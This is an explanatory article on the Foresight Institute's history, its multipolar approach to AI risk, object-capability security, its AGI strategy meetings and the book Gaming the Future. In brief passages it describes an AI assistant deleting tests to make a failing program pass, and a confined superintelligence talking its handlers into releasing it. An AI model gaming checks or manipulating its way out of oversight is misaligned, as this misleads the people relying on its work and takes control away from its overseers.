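# The Foresight Institute's intelligent cooperation programme and its AI safety grants

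## What the Foresight Institute is, and the ideas its AI work started from

The Foresight Institute is a non-profit in San Francisco that supports research on emerging technologies through grants, prizes, fellowships and meetings. For most of its history it focused mainly on nanotechnology, especially the idea of building things atom by atom. Since 2017 it has also worked on the risks of artificial intelligence. It holds that advanced AI will be safest in a world where many people, institutions and AI systems keep one another in check, and no single party controls the rest. Foresight calls its aim intelligent voluntary cooperation, in which many different minds, human and artificial, pursue their own goals through arrangements that each accepts freely. The programme has produced a book, *Gaming the Future*, and has funded outside research on AI safety since August 2023.

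By 2024 AI safety was the largest single item in Foresight's budget. The AI safety programme cost $1,521,588 that year, about 41% of total expenses of $3,749,518, according to Foresight's audited accounts (Foresight Institute, 2026). This figure probably excludes staff time, because the accounts list payroll separately. In 2021 the whole organisation spent about $1.05 million, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*. Foresight's revenue grew from roughly $500,000 in 2020 to $9.4 million in 2024.

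### From molecular machines to AI

Eric Drexler, one of the originators of nanotechnology as a field, and Christine Peterson, who writes and lectures on it, founded Foresight in 1986. Some texts give the year as 1987, including a description in Foresight's own voice on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Foresight Institute* page, but 1986 has better support. The history on Foresight's website ties the founding to the publication of Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* in spring 1986, and lists a January 1987 symposium at MIT among the group's early efforts. Foresight's *Vision Weekend* page advertised a June 2026 conference in London as a celebration of the fortieth anniversary. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page also gives 1986, though the funder may have copied the date from Foresight.

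Drexler's *Engines of Creation* largely explains why a nanotechnology group would care about AI. The book proposed molecular machines, called assemblers, that could put atoms wherever a designer wanted them. Assemblers would be of limited use without designs to build, so Drexler expected artificial intelligence to take over much of scientific inquiry and engineering design. He left open whether these AI systems would be conscious. Some thirty years later, the Foresight Institute described advanced nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the two capabilities at the centre of the book's web of technologies. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

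The book also described swarms of self-copying machines running out of control, a scenario that became known as "gray goo" and later put many scientists off the subject. Drexler did not think bans would help. He thought commercial and military competition would bring the most powerful technologies into existence anyway, and a local ban would drive the work underground or offshore. His alternatives included sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, assemblers that could make only approved products, and open development by a large consortium, so that no country would have reason to suspect another of preparing for war. Foresight later took much the same approach to AI, assuming that the technology was coming and working on defences and on arrangements between rivals.

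Still, AI was a side interest for about three decades. The Foresight Institute (1988) listed Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, on its board of advisers in its October newsletter. The first post on Foresight's blog, in May 2000, announced a paper on building a general intelligence that could rewrite its own source code. A 2010 conference was on the combination of molecular manufacturing and AGI. But most of Foresight's some twenty technical conferences were on nanotechnology, and it gave yearly prizes in the same field. The Foresight Institute says atomically precise manufacturing has always been its primary concern.

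The change was partly due to who belonged to Foresight's community. Foresight's staff say they choose topics by weighing how much attention an issue already gets against what that community could add. It included people who had spent their careers on computer security and cryptography, and few other groups were bringing such people together with AI safety researchers.

Allison Duettmann led the organisation through most of this shift. Duettmann studied philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, with a focus on the philosophy of AI, and joined Foresight in 2015. Duettmann was president and chief executive until October 2026, according to Foresight's *Allison Duettmann* page, and now sits on the board. An earlier version of the profile credits Duettmann with co-initiating the AI safety grants. Peterson, the co-founder, is back in charge as interim president, according to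 Foresight's *About* page. James C. Bennett, a director listed on that page, was already on the board in 1988.

### The vocabulary

Most research on AI safety is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, an AI assistant asked to make a failing program pass its tests might delete the tests, which meets the literal request but is not what the programmer wanted. Alignment research tries to prevent such failures, including in systems far more capable than the people supervising them.

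Alignment does not specify whose intentions an AI serves, so an AI that faithfully carried out one dictator's wishes would count as aligned. A singleton is a single decision-maker with effective control over the world. It could be an AI, a government, or a company whose AI had pulled so far ahead that no state could refuse its demands. A multipolar scenario is a future in which many AIs, people and institutions hold power and none dominates. An example would be today's world of rival states and companies with capable AI systems added.

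Foresight prefers the multipolar future, which raises the question of how anything gets better when nobody is in charge and the parties want different things. Foresight's writers favour an answer from economics. A change is Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, as each party judges for itself. Say one program holds a block of computer memory that is worth 2 units of money to it, and another program could put the same block to a use worth 5. If the second buys the memory for 3, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 2, without the two having to agree about what memory is for.

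In a review on the Foresight Institute's page for the book *Gaming the Future*, the AI researcher Peter Norvig describes this idea as people with diverse goals voluntarily making small choices that improve things for some without harming others. Mark S. Miller, who wrote the book with Duettmann and Peterson, uses the word "Paretotropism" for civilisation's imperfect movement towards states that are better for some and worse for nobody, according to a Foresight events page.

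The standard has two weaknesses. First, it takes the starting point as given, so if one party already owns nearly everything, no change that takes anything from that party against its will can qualify. Second, people can easily claim that a deal meets the standard by counting only those who signed it. If the buyer in the example wants the memory to send fraudulent emails, both traders are better off, but the trade is still not Pareto-preferred because it leaves the victims worse off.

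Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. AI that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, but a funder can still pay people to find and repair flaws in widely used programs before attackers have equally good tools. The approach suits an organisation that doubts bans will hold, because it doesn't require anyone to stop development. However, the funder must correctly guess whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more.

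### Markets inside computers

Miller is the main link between these general ideas and computer science. Miller designed programming languages for secure cooperation, is chief scientist at the software company Agoric, and has been a research fellow at Foresight. In 1988, while at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Miller wrote three papers with Drexler, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, on what they called agoric computing, after the Greek word for a marketplace.

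The main paper, Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988), compares large computer systems to human societies. Both have to coordinate many activities even though no single participant knows much about the whole. Societies have experimented with ways to do this for thousands of years, and Miller and Drexler thought programmers should borrow the results, "at least on a trial basis". They proposed agoric systems, in which programs buy and sell the resources they need.

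Owners of storage space and processor time would charge programs for using them. Suppose a search program pays 1 unit for storage and 3 for processor time to answer a query. It adds a royalty of 1 for its author and charges 5 to the program that asked, say one that writes reports. That program adds its own costs and charges the total to the person who wanted the report. The user ends up paying for everything, and people who write useful programs earn an income. If the user owns the machine and all the programs on it, the money comes back to them. Miller and Drexler admit that this system takes some computing effort, but hope the prices will make up for it by showing which activities deserve the resources.

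Their case against central planning comes mostly from the economist Friedrich Hayek. An operating system normally divides a machine's resources among programs by fixed, general rules written in advance. The thousands of programmers who wrote those programs know how urgent a particular task is and what it could do without, but no central scheduler can collect all that they know. Prices can convey some of this knowledge. A program needs only to sell its output for more than its inputs cost, and as long as prices reflect what the rest of the system would give for those inputs, this rule steers resources towards more valuable uses.

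Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, worked out how to schedule processor time by auction and manage storage through a series of negotiations. The storage scheme also addresses an old problem, in which two discarded pieces of software keep referring to each other, so each appears to be still needed. It can clear away such loops even when the pieces are on machines whose owners don't trust one another.

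The proposal combined markets with some central direction. *Markets and Computation* takes up the economist Ronald Coase's question of why firms exist if markets are so efficient. Coase answered that trading has costs, because somebody has to find a partner, negotiate and keep accounts. Very small programs could not bear those costs, so Miller and Drexler expected them to group into something like firms, which would be centrally directed internally and trade with one another. The paper also has a section on why, if the idea was so good, nobody had built such a system yet.

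Two further points in the paper matter for AI. The first is whether programs would be clever enough to trade, a worry that now looks dated. Miller and Drexler pointed to laboratory auctions in which human traders could only make and accept simple bids, as a hint that markets demand little of their participants. The second is that a computer system can make theft impossible, rather than only punishing it afterwards as a legal system does. If that holds for AI systems too, a society of people and AIs might rest on rules that don't depend on anyone's good behaviour.

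Miller later applied this picture to AI at the opening session of Foresight's cooperation group, which Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro* summarises. Miller said that developers were building many intelligent systems for particular tasks, inside a society that was adapting to them. As these systems grew more intelligent, they would come to be in the position people are in now, pursuing their goals in surroundings shaped largely by other agents. This forecast assumes that no system gets so far ahead that it can stop bargaining, whereas people who fear a singleton expect one system to do that. When someone at the same session asked whether the internet is inherently non-violent, the answer was that this is approximately true only within the digital realm, since software connected to physical devices can hurt people.

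### Rights that a program can hold

Trade needs property, and property inside a computer needs some way to stop programs from taking resources without permission. Miller's preferred tool is the object capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) explains it with two commands from the Unix family of operating systems, each of which copies the contents of one file into another.

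The first command consists of the name of a program, cp, and the names of two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The program receives only the file names, as text, so it has to find and open the files itself. Because the user could name any files, cp must be able to open every file the user can open. A flaw or malicious code hidden in cp therefore puts all the user's files at risk, even though the job involves only two of them.

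The second command uses a program called cat. The user's command shell, the program that reads what the user types, first opens both files. It then passes cat two file descriptors, which are numbered handles to open files, one for reading and one for writing. The resulting copy is the same, but cat doesn't have to look anything up, and the two handles are all the access the task requires. On an ordinary Unix machine, cat still runs with all the user's permissions. Miller and Shapiro argue that a system could remove those permissions and cat would work just as well.

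The handles are safe to rely on because a program cannot invent one. UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture explains that a process cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a number. It has to inherit the handle from the process that started it or receive it from another process. Object-capability systems extend this rule to every resource. A program can use a resource only if the program's creator supplied the reference, if it created the resource, or if another program that already had access passed the reference on. If no chain of references connects two parts of a system, neither can affect the other by any permitted route. An engineer can check this by tracing the references, without reading the programs' code.

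That last property makes the idea attractive for AI, where nobody can fully understand the code by reading it. Security researchers had long objected that capabilities were too rigid, and some had published proofs that a capability system could not take back a right once it had granted it. Miller and Shapiro replied that the proofs covered only who held which permission, not what programs do with those permissions. An owner who wants to lend a file and be able to withdraw it later can hand over a small go-between program that forwards requests to the file until the owner switches it off. The go-between is short enough to check, and the borrower can be any size and need not be trusted.

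Few everyday systems work this way. Miller told the cooperation group that the world's software is "insecurable", and that engineers have known how to do better since the 1970s, but that markets reward functionality and not security. (This is a slightly uncomfortable diagnosis for someone who wants to organise computing through markets. Miller expected the incentives to change once automated hacking tools were testing every system constantly.)

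Capabilities also have limits that better engineering of this kind would not remove. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert channels, in which programs communicate through side effects such as timing rather than through references they hold. A program can also always misuse the access it legitimately has. With its two handles, cat cannot touch the user's email, but it can still fill bar.txt with nonsense. Similarly, an AI agent with access to only one bank account could not reach any others, but it could still empty that one.

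## 2017 to 2019: a decentralised approach to AI risk and the AGI strategy meetings

In March 2017, at a colloquium on catastrophic risk in Los Angeles, Foresight's leaders applied these ideas about trade and computer security to the dangers of AI. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* offers a set of options rather than a single strategy. Its proposals avoid central control, which the three consider a danger in itself. Every proposal depends on computers that attackers can't break into.

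The paper treats the nearer risks as limited versions of the later ones. Biotechnology already uses molecular machines, but only kinds similar to those in nature, so a biological attack is a limited version of what advanced nanotechnology would allow, as hacking is of what AGI could do. A world safe from AGI would therefore also be safe from hackers, and Peterson and colleagues thought that working on today's attacks would teach people how to handle the later ones.

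Peterson and colleagues expected advanced nanotechnology to take decades, and worried less about accidents than about deliberate abuse. Satellites can spot a nuclear weapons site, but a few people in a small laboratory could make molecular weapons with general-purpose equipment. Catching them would require near-total surveillance. Peterson and colleagues wanted an automated network of monitors that would reveal nothing to any human until somebody crossed a limit agreed in advance. The monitors would also watch one another, and could act against an attacker or a faulty monitor.

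Engineers could design such a defence long before anyone could build it, leaving time for everyone to agree to switch it on together. But the same designs would make a surprise attack more tempting. A country close to building the machines might strike first only because it feared a rival would. "We see no simple answer to this challenge", they wrote.

### Why insecure computers come first

Monitoring networks, automated contracts and limits on what an AI may do all run on computers. Peterson and colleagues expected that even if the first AGI were perfectly sealed in a box, the knowledge of how to build one would spread and some people would release their own. Only rules enforced by other software would limit those systems, and the rules would fail if an AGI could break into the machines enforcing them.

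Techniques such as object capabilities were already available, but the multi-trillion-dollar software industry was built on other methods. A small company can usually get away with weak security because attackers prefer bigger targets, and once it is big it can afford to manage the damage. According to the paper, a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than an insecure one is very unlikely to be widely adopted. Peterson and colleagues also did not expect a disaster to help much, because frightened organisations would probably spend more on the accepted practices that had just failed.

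They hoped for what they called genetic takeover, a term from biology for a new system growing alongside an old one until it can replace it, as personal computers did with mainframes. One candidate for the new system was seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security, which had also withstood a full-scale simulated attack. Blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, were another. Bitcoin and Ethereum were under constant attack and their users had little recourse after a theft, so weak projects failed early.

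Ethereum is a less encouraging example than Peterson and colleagues hoped, because it was designed to have no central authority but still fell back on a political decision once enough money was at stake. In 2016 hackers took about $60 million from the DAO, a program running on Ethereum, and the community then changed Ethereum's software to undo the theft. Peterson and colleagues thought this set a terrible precedent, because nobody was supposed to be able to override the rules.

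The paper argues that a valid security proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, so secure systems built before AGI would stay secure afterwards. This is true of what the proof covers, but seL4's proof assumes that the hardware matches its design, and a manufacturer could have built in a trap door. The paper's remedy is to lay out the chip differently in every unit, but it treats this as unadoptable, since it would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten.

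No proof covers the people operating the machine, either. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had suggested that a confined superintelligence might talk its handlers into releasing it. Peterson and colleagues found it implausible that people would be so gullible and proposed experiments to measure this. This seems to be the weakest part of their security case.

The paper's most urgent recommendation is to rebuild the software of the US electric grid around capabilities, which has nothing to do with AGI. The insurer Lloyd's had estimated that an attack on the grid could cost up to $1 trillion.

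### The case against one controller

Bostrom's main worry was that one AI would improve very suddenly, take over the world and pursue whatever goal it had. Peterson and colleagues agreed that a sudden rise was both more likely and more dangerous than a gradual one, but disagreed with his proposal that designers give the first such system the right goal. They argued that designers with enough control to do that should also be able to stop the system from taking over. They wanted designers to use that control to spread the technology among many parties at once, so that many AIs would serve different ends and none could dominate.

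They had two main objections to looking for the right goal. First, it would require knowing what humans really want, which philosophers have disputed for thousands of years, and the technology would probably arrive before the answer. Second, even success would produce a benevolent dictator. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that political thought only advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

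They also argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it uses people and machines to solve problems that no individual could. It has no overall goal but tends towards Pareto-preferred changes, a tendency Miller calls Paretotropism. They wanted AIs to join this arrangement, under checks like those of the US Constitution. They thought the Constitution's designers mainly wanted to avoid tyranny and accepted a slower government in exchange. They also counted OpenAI as an ally, since its founders had described wide distribution of AI as a safety strategy.

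This argument overlooks that designers who could share the first AGI might not want to, since sharing would mean giving up an unprecedented advantage. Peterson and colleagues also wrote that civilisation has already been tested against superintelligences, in the form of companies and states. They acknowledged that some of the work these institutions do can go no faster than a human can think. Because companies and states are also made of people, their good behaviour is only modest evidence about AIs.

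Peterson and colleagues addressed one serious failure of their scheme. Voluntary trade serves people only while they have something to trade, and AGI could make human labour nearly worthless. Their remedy was Inheritance Day, an idea from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Everyone alive on a chosen date would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of each share would stay in trust at first, so that people couldn't squander it before learning to manage it. Nobody has worked out what would count as an equal share, and the plan would work only if whoever is powerful by then respects the titles.

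### 2017: timelines and policy

On 10 August 2017 Foresight brought 22 people to San Francisco for the first of three yearly strategy meetings on AGI. Four came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Others came from OpenAI, Google Brain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Most of what is known about the meetings comes from Foresight's own reports.

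The participants doubted that anyone could forecast AGI well. Duettmann's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives estimates from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of 0 came from particular definitions, such as one that counts civilisation as a superintelligence already. Many participants put substantial probability on AGI within 25 years, and the group gave some weight to arrival in 5 to 10 years.

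They disagreed on whether to hurry. One argument for speed was that hardware keeps improving, so an AGI built later could improve itself more abruptly. Another was that a careful developer might quickly build a minimal system that could stop anyone hostile from taking over. The argument for waiting drew on Drexler's proposal to automate research and other work through many separate AI services. If those services were good enough, there would be little need for a general agent, and society could put off building one until it knew how to do so safely.

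The group discussed five ways for rivals to cooperate:

- AI developers could trade data, although the free data on the internet might already be enough for AGI.
- Regulators could sort AI systems into green, yellow and red classes. Hardware would be fairly easy to monitor, but software wouldn't.
- A global council could oversee AGI, with the United Nations' difficulty in enforcing its decisions.
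- Governments could bind themselves with smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A state that broke the agreement might have its national secrets released.
- Everyone could treat safe AI as a common project, like the physics laboratory CERN. Duettmann doubted that this would outweigh the incentive to cheat and move first.

The smart contracts are the closest of these to Foresight's own programme, and they look the most dangerous. An attacker or a programming error could trigger the penalty when nobody had cheated. The report compares this danger to that of the doomsday machines imagined during the Cold War.

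The meeting reached no consensus on Foresight's preference for a multipolar world. Supporters pointed to the record of totalitarian regimes. Critics said that such a world is safe in the long run only if defence keeps beating offence. If several powers have conflicting aims and each expects to hold a brief lead in weapons now and then, each has a reason to attack during its own lead, before another power gets one. Others argued that a single clear leader could slow down for safety without losing its lead, whereas close rivals would cut corners.

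Participants were similarly split over computer security. Some thought leaving systems open to attack might be useful, because a leading power could then slow a rival by hacking it instead of bombing it. Others thought this could destabilise everything.

### 2018: coordination and the great powers

Attendance more than doubled in 2018, to about fifty people, some of whom took part remotely. They included researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and specialists in Chinese politics and military strategy. In a survey, 72% of respondents had chosen coordination, especially between the great powers, as the topic.

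In their report *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues compared a race for AGI with the nuclear arms race and thought AGI would be harder to manage, partly because it promises profit as well as power. Inspectors would also struggle to tell a dangerous AI project from a harmless one, or even to find all the projects. The report was written before training a leading model took enormous data centres. A country that merely suspected a rival was close to AGI might also attack to prevent it.

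The report draws on a mathematical model in which teams race to build a powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In this model, openness between developers can help or hurt. A team far ahead can be careful without losing the race, so it helps if everyone knows about its lead. If the teams are level, knowing this tempts each of them to skimp a little more. Duettmann and colleagues expected that in practice sharing information would mostly build trust, but they offered no evidence for this.

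They advised rivals to start with small, concrete problems, such as rules for self-driving cars, to build habits and contacts for later. They trusted researchers and private groups more than governments, and expected Washington to largely ignore AGI in the near future. This is in tension with the 2017 paper, which had praised slow, divided government as a protection against tyranny. A slow government does limit the harm a rash ruler can do, but it also has trouble responding to a technology that changes quickly.

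The report acknowledges that its authors had mostly Western backgrounds. Although it is largely about coordinating with China, its participant list includes no mainland Chinese affiliations. Enthusiasm for smart contracts had cooled. The report says that it may be impossible to write complete contracts between powerful parties or to tie them to real-world consequences, and that blockchains might be more useful as tamper-evident public records.

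Duettmann edited *Artificial Superintelligence* (2019), a collection of papers on coordination, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had taken part in the 2018 meeting. It first appeared as a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. In the collection, David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes what can go wrong when several AI systems pursue their goals in the same environment. One system might feed another false data, for example, or several might together cause a harm that none would have caused alone. Another paper proposes controlling AI through shared ledgers, with smart contracts and a permanent record of which software components each system uses. Such ledgers might support the multipolar idea by helping many AIs check one another, but Manheim's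 paper shows that adding more AIs also adds new ways to fail.

### 2019: from rivalry to cooperation

The third meeting, on 20 June 2019, again drew about fifty people. The participant list has six people from the Future of Humanity Institute, three from DeepMind and three from the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits. It lists Tasha McCauley under OpenAI without giving her role. Foresight was in regular contact with the main AI safety organisations, although people who attended its meetings did not necessarily agree with it.

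The aim this time was to reframe competition as a set of shared problems. Brian Tse of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed an initiative to connect Chinese and foreign AI developers on reducing risks, because no mechanism for this existed. In Jeffrey Ladish's session, a common interest emerged even on nuclear weapons. AI could make false alarms of a missile launch less likely, which would help every country. But it could also speed up weapons and leave leaders less time to think.

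Pindar Wong, of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative, suggested that AI chips could issue digital tokens as proof of the training done on them. A sudden jump in tokens issued would warn other countries of a possible breakthrough. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report of the meeting by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, doesn't specify how large a jump would count. The scheme would presumably miss training done on chips that don't issue tokens.

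OpenAI had just withheld its full GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and in other sessions participants discussed delaying releases, adding a section on risks to research papers, and having an outside panel look for harms before publication. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reviewed more than two dozen project ideas from an earlier conference. At least a dozen still lacked a clear leader or a host institution. Aguirre thought the field had plenty of ideas and volunteers but was mainly short of capable people to lead projects.

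Peterson, Miller and Duettmann discussed a book draft on intelligent voluntary cooperation in their session, comparing it with Drexler's plan for AI services. Both aim to avoid a singleton, but Drexler's services would have no goals of their own, while the book's approach was meant to prepare for AIs that acquired goals. Secure computers would first keep dealings between people and AIs voluntary. AIs with many different goals would then mostly benefit from cooperating.

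The economist Robin Hanson then led a session on what could go wrong if the decentralised approach worked. Humans might slowly lose influence to AIs that didn't share their values. War between the many powers might become permanent, as in medieval Europe. Competition over many generations might eliminate consciousness if minds without it were more efficient. Participants discussed insurance against losing one's job to a machine, but a local insurer would need backing from companies around the world in case it couldn't pay. They left the larger questions open and suggested studying whether these dangers came from AI or were old problems of civilisation.

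## 2020 to 2022: the argument of the book Gaming the Future

The book draft that Peterson, Miller and Duettmann discussed at the 2019 meeting became *Gaming the Future*, which Foresight Institute published in 2022. The print edition has 182 pages, and the chapters are also on the newsletter site Substack. Many of the ideas came from speakers at Foresight's seminars on cooperation. Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation* (2021) lists talks by Daniel Ellsberg on nuclear war, David Brin on surveillance and Gillian Hadfield on contracts, and all three subjects appear in the finished chapters. The authors wanted readers to keep improving the text. Subscribers could join weekly discussions through Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future Book Club* and compete for bounties attached to the chapters.

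The authors borrow their picture of history from the computer game *Civilization*. Every player inherits a position from earlier players and leaves one to later players, and doing nothing is also a move. They ask which rules would suit players who want very different things, when some of those players will be machines. Their answer rests on six premises:

1. People want different things, and thousands of years of philosophy have not brought them to agree. Artificial minds will differ even more.
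2. Voluntary dealings serve most goals, because players generally accept only what they expect to gain from.
3. Civilisation is already a superintelligence. It combines the knowledge of billions of people and their institutions, and mostly serves human interests.
4. Better tools for finding partners, striking deals and keeping promises would make it more intelligent.
5. Dealings stay voluntary only if nobody can win by force, so civilisation needs physical and digital defences that no single party controls.
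6. AIs will join as new players, and the same rules can cover them.

They conclude that people should extend this system to AIs instead of building one supremely powerful AI and trying to give it good goals. The argument depends most on the premise about defence, because a player who can simply take things has little need to bargain.

### Different values and a deal that both sides want

*1. Meet the Players* describes players whose values sometimes fit together and sometimes clash, including a few who want to destroy the playing field. The authors add an argument about AIs that draws on evolution. Caring for children helped human genes spread, but parents came to value it as an end in itself. The authors think the same could happen as AIs specialise, with tasks they do for others slowly becoming goals of their own. Nobody would have chosen those goals, and they would be very hard to predict.

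One reader on the forum LessWrong, where Duettmann later posted a simplified version of the book, thought that a lot of disagreement comes from different beliefs about how the world works, not from different values. The reader suggested AI advisers as a remedy, and Duettmann agreed. This somewhat weakens the first premise as it applies to people. It weakens the case about machines less, because their goals could differ from human ones even if everybody agreed on the facts.

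Foresight Institute's *4. Skim the Manual* makes the case for voluntary dealings and includes a diagram of two players, Alice and Bob, and the possible futures each prefers. The diagram has no numbers, so the ones below are invented. Suppose Alice and Bob farm neighbouring fields beside a stream. They could dig an irrigation channel together, or Alice could dam the stream for her own use. Each number is how good that person judges the outcome to be for themselves.

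| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Shared channel | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Alice's dam | 25 | 6 | 31 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the channel to the status quo, so it is Pareto-preferred and they can agree on it. The dam has the largest combined payoff but leaves Bob 4 worse off, so he would veto it. Alice might build the dam anyway and tell Bob that she gains more than he loses.

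Gaming the Future objects that this leads to fights. If Bob expects the dam, he may wreck Alice's equipment first. If that would leave him with 7 and her with 5, attacking looks sensible to him, because the dam would give him only 6. Alice can foresee this, so she has a reason to strike even earlier. Both could end up well below the status quo, although both would have been happy with the channel. The book calls this a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and gives the Cold War as an example. A dependable rule against acting without consent removes the reason to strike first. The hope is that the rule can become a Schelling point, a solution people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Rivers often become borders in this way.

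They also doubt that sums mean much between very different minds. If Bob's satisfaction is rescored on a scale with numbers ten times as large, the sums become 110 for the status quo, 134 for the channel and 85 for the dam. The dam goes from the best outcome to the worst, though nothing about Alice or Bob has changed. Bob still likes the channel and vetoes the dam. A rule based on consent needs only each player's own ranking, so it could in principle cover minds that share no scale with people.

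A veto doesn't have to rule out the dam. With the original numbers, if Alice can compensate Bob, she could build the dam and pay him 7. She would then have 18 and he would have 13, which both prefer to the channel. So the obstacle is often that nobody has found the right deal or can be sure the other side will keep it, and the authors want new technology mainly to solve these problems.

*Gaming the Future* concedes that people sometimes turn down deals that would help them, out of envy or a sense of fairness, and treats this as a human tendency that limits what cooperation can achieve. A reader on LessWrong argued that refusing can be wise. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split 10 tokens, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A split of 9 and 1 is better for both than nothing, but someone who always accepts 1 will never get a better offer. The reply agreed, and said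 that voluntary cooperation should be the overall strategy whether or not it leads to Pareto-preferred results. This is a significant concession, since the book recommends consent largely because it tends to produce such results.

Gaming the Future cites the decline of violence as historical evidence for voluntary dealings. It gives estimates that violence caused from under 5% to about 60% of deaths in various prehistoric and stateless societies, while international violence caused 0.04% of the world's deaths in 2007. The 2007 figure leaves out murders and civil wars, so the comparison overstates the decline. A footnote mentions researchers who suspect that the long peace since 1945 is only a gap between major wars. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose history of violence the authors rely on, gives much of the credit for the decline to governments with a monopoly on force, which is awkward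 for the book's argument for less central power.

### Civilisation as a superintelligence

The claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence comes from the 2017 paper. Gaming the Future explains how civilisation combines its members' knowledge, using a post office as an example. A customer can send a parcel without knowing about lorries and flight schedules, and the clerk can accept it without knowing that it's a birthday present. The counter between them lets each use the other's knowledge without learning it. Programmers divide software in the same way, into parts that send one another requests but can't access one another's contents. The authors think ignorance of other people's plans limits civilisation more than conflicts of interest do.

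They also believe this superintelligence is already aligned with human interests. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, compared with about one in ten in 2015. They think the superintelligence's lack of an overall goal makes it safer, because there is no goal to get wrong.

The figures support a weaker claim, that trade and technology have served most people well while people did nearly all the thinking and owned nearly everything. But in the same chapters, the authors blame human atrocities against animals on the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. Civilisation grew richer and more capable while these atrocities went on, and animals had no way to bargain with it.

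### Smart contracts and cryptocommerce

Foresight Institute's *5. Improve Cooperation* describes technologies for better cooperation. They address the problem of trading with someone you have no reason to trust. In the chapter's example, Bob would pay 10 shekels for a gourd, but the seller is anonymous and could take the money without delivering the gourd. Bob knows this and doesn't pay, so a trade that both wanted never happens. People usually solve this by trusting a third party, such as a court, a bank or a credit card company. That costs money, and most disputes are too small to take to court.

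A smart contract does this job with a program. Bob puts his 10 shekels under the program's control, and it releases them to the seller on proof of delivery. The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed the idea in the 1990s and compared it to a vending machine. The machine holds both the drink and the coin before it releases either, and a customer who walks away halfway through leaves behind any coins already inserted.

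The program still has to run on a computer whose owner could tamper with the program. *Gaming the Future* proposes blockchains as the solution. Many machines with different owners repeat the same calculation and check one another's results, so a cheat would have to corrupt a large share of them. Cryptocommerce is trade and contracts that rely on blockchains and other cryptographic tools instead of a central authority.

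These tools work best for things that exist only inside computers. A program can move digital money by itself, but it can't detect whether a gourd has arrived. Some person or sensor has to report the delivery, and Bob and the seller have to trust that report. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. *Gaming the Future* treats it as a good sign that the field has got far enough to run into this problem. One existing approach pays many people to report what happened, and they risk their reputations if they lie.

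*Gaming the Future* argues for leaving some judgements to people. Its best example is AMIX, an online market for information designed in the 1980s. A customer, Barbara, asks whether a co-working space in Palo Alto makes sense, and a consultant sends her a report. If she does nothing for thirty days, the software pays the consultant in full. To stop the payment, she has to state that the report doesn't meet her terms, and arbitrators both sides picked in advance then decide. With an ordinary contract, Barbara could keep the money and leave the consultant to sue. AMIX kept human judges but made the customer start the dispute, so fewer disputes should reach them.

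Larger groups have a different difficulty. Suppose a software improvement costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. If each pays $80, each gains $20, but everyone is tempted to let the others pay. An assurance contract, as used on Kickstarter, collects the money only if enough people pledge, but somebody who expects it to fail has no reason to pledge. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay a prize to those who pledged if the target isn't met. With a $5 prize, somebody who pledges gains $20 if all the others pledge and $5 if they don't, while somebody who stays out gains nothing. This result depends on all ten pledges being needed. If twenty people would benefit and ten pledges were enough, somebody who expected ten others to pledge would do best to stay out and get the improvement free.

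Quadratic funding, another of the chapter's proposals, uses outside money to reward projects with many supporters. A project's funding is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A hundred gifts of $1 produce 100 squared, or 10,000, while one gift of $100 produces only 100. But the $100 donor could open a hundred accounts and give $1 from each, so somebody has to check that each account belongs to a different person. Such checks are hard to reconcile with the pseudonyms that the same chapter recommends for online life.

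Gaming the Future proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to make pseudonyms compatible with trust. These proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a user could prove that they had earned a good reputation on one website without revealing their name there. The authors also need these proofs to fix a flaw in most blockchains, which publish every transaction. Anyone can study the record and work out who is rich, which helps kidnappers, blackmailers and corrupt governments. When the authors wrote the book, private digital money existed but private smart contracts were not yet generally practical, and the book assumes that they will become so.

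Their confidence in blockchains seems too high. They write that nobody can shut down a contract on Ethereum, yet in 2017 they complained about how Ethereum's community reversed the DAO theft. A reader commented under the chapter that decentralised in theory is not decentralised in practice, and linked to an essay about this by the critic Molly White. The comment has no visible reply from the authors. They also admit in a footnote that a few Chinese operations were doing a growing share of the work of running blockchains. If a few operators control most of the machines, users have to trust those operators much as they used to trust a bank.

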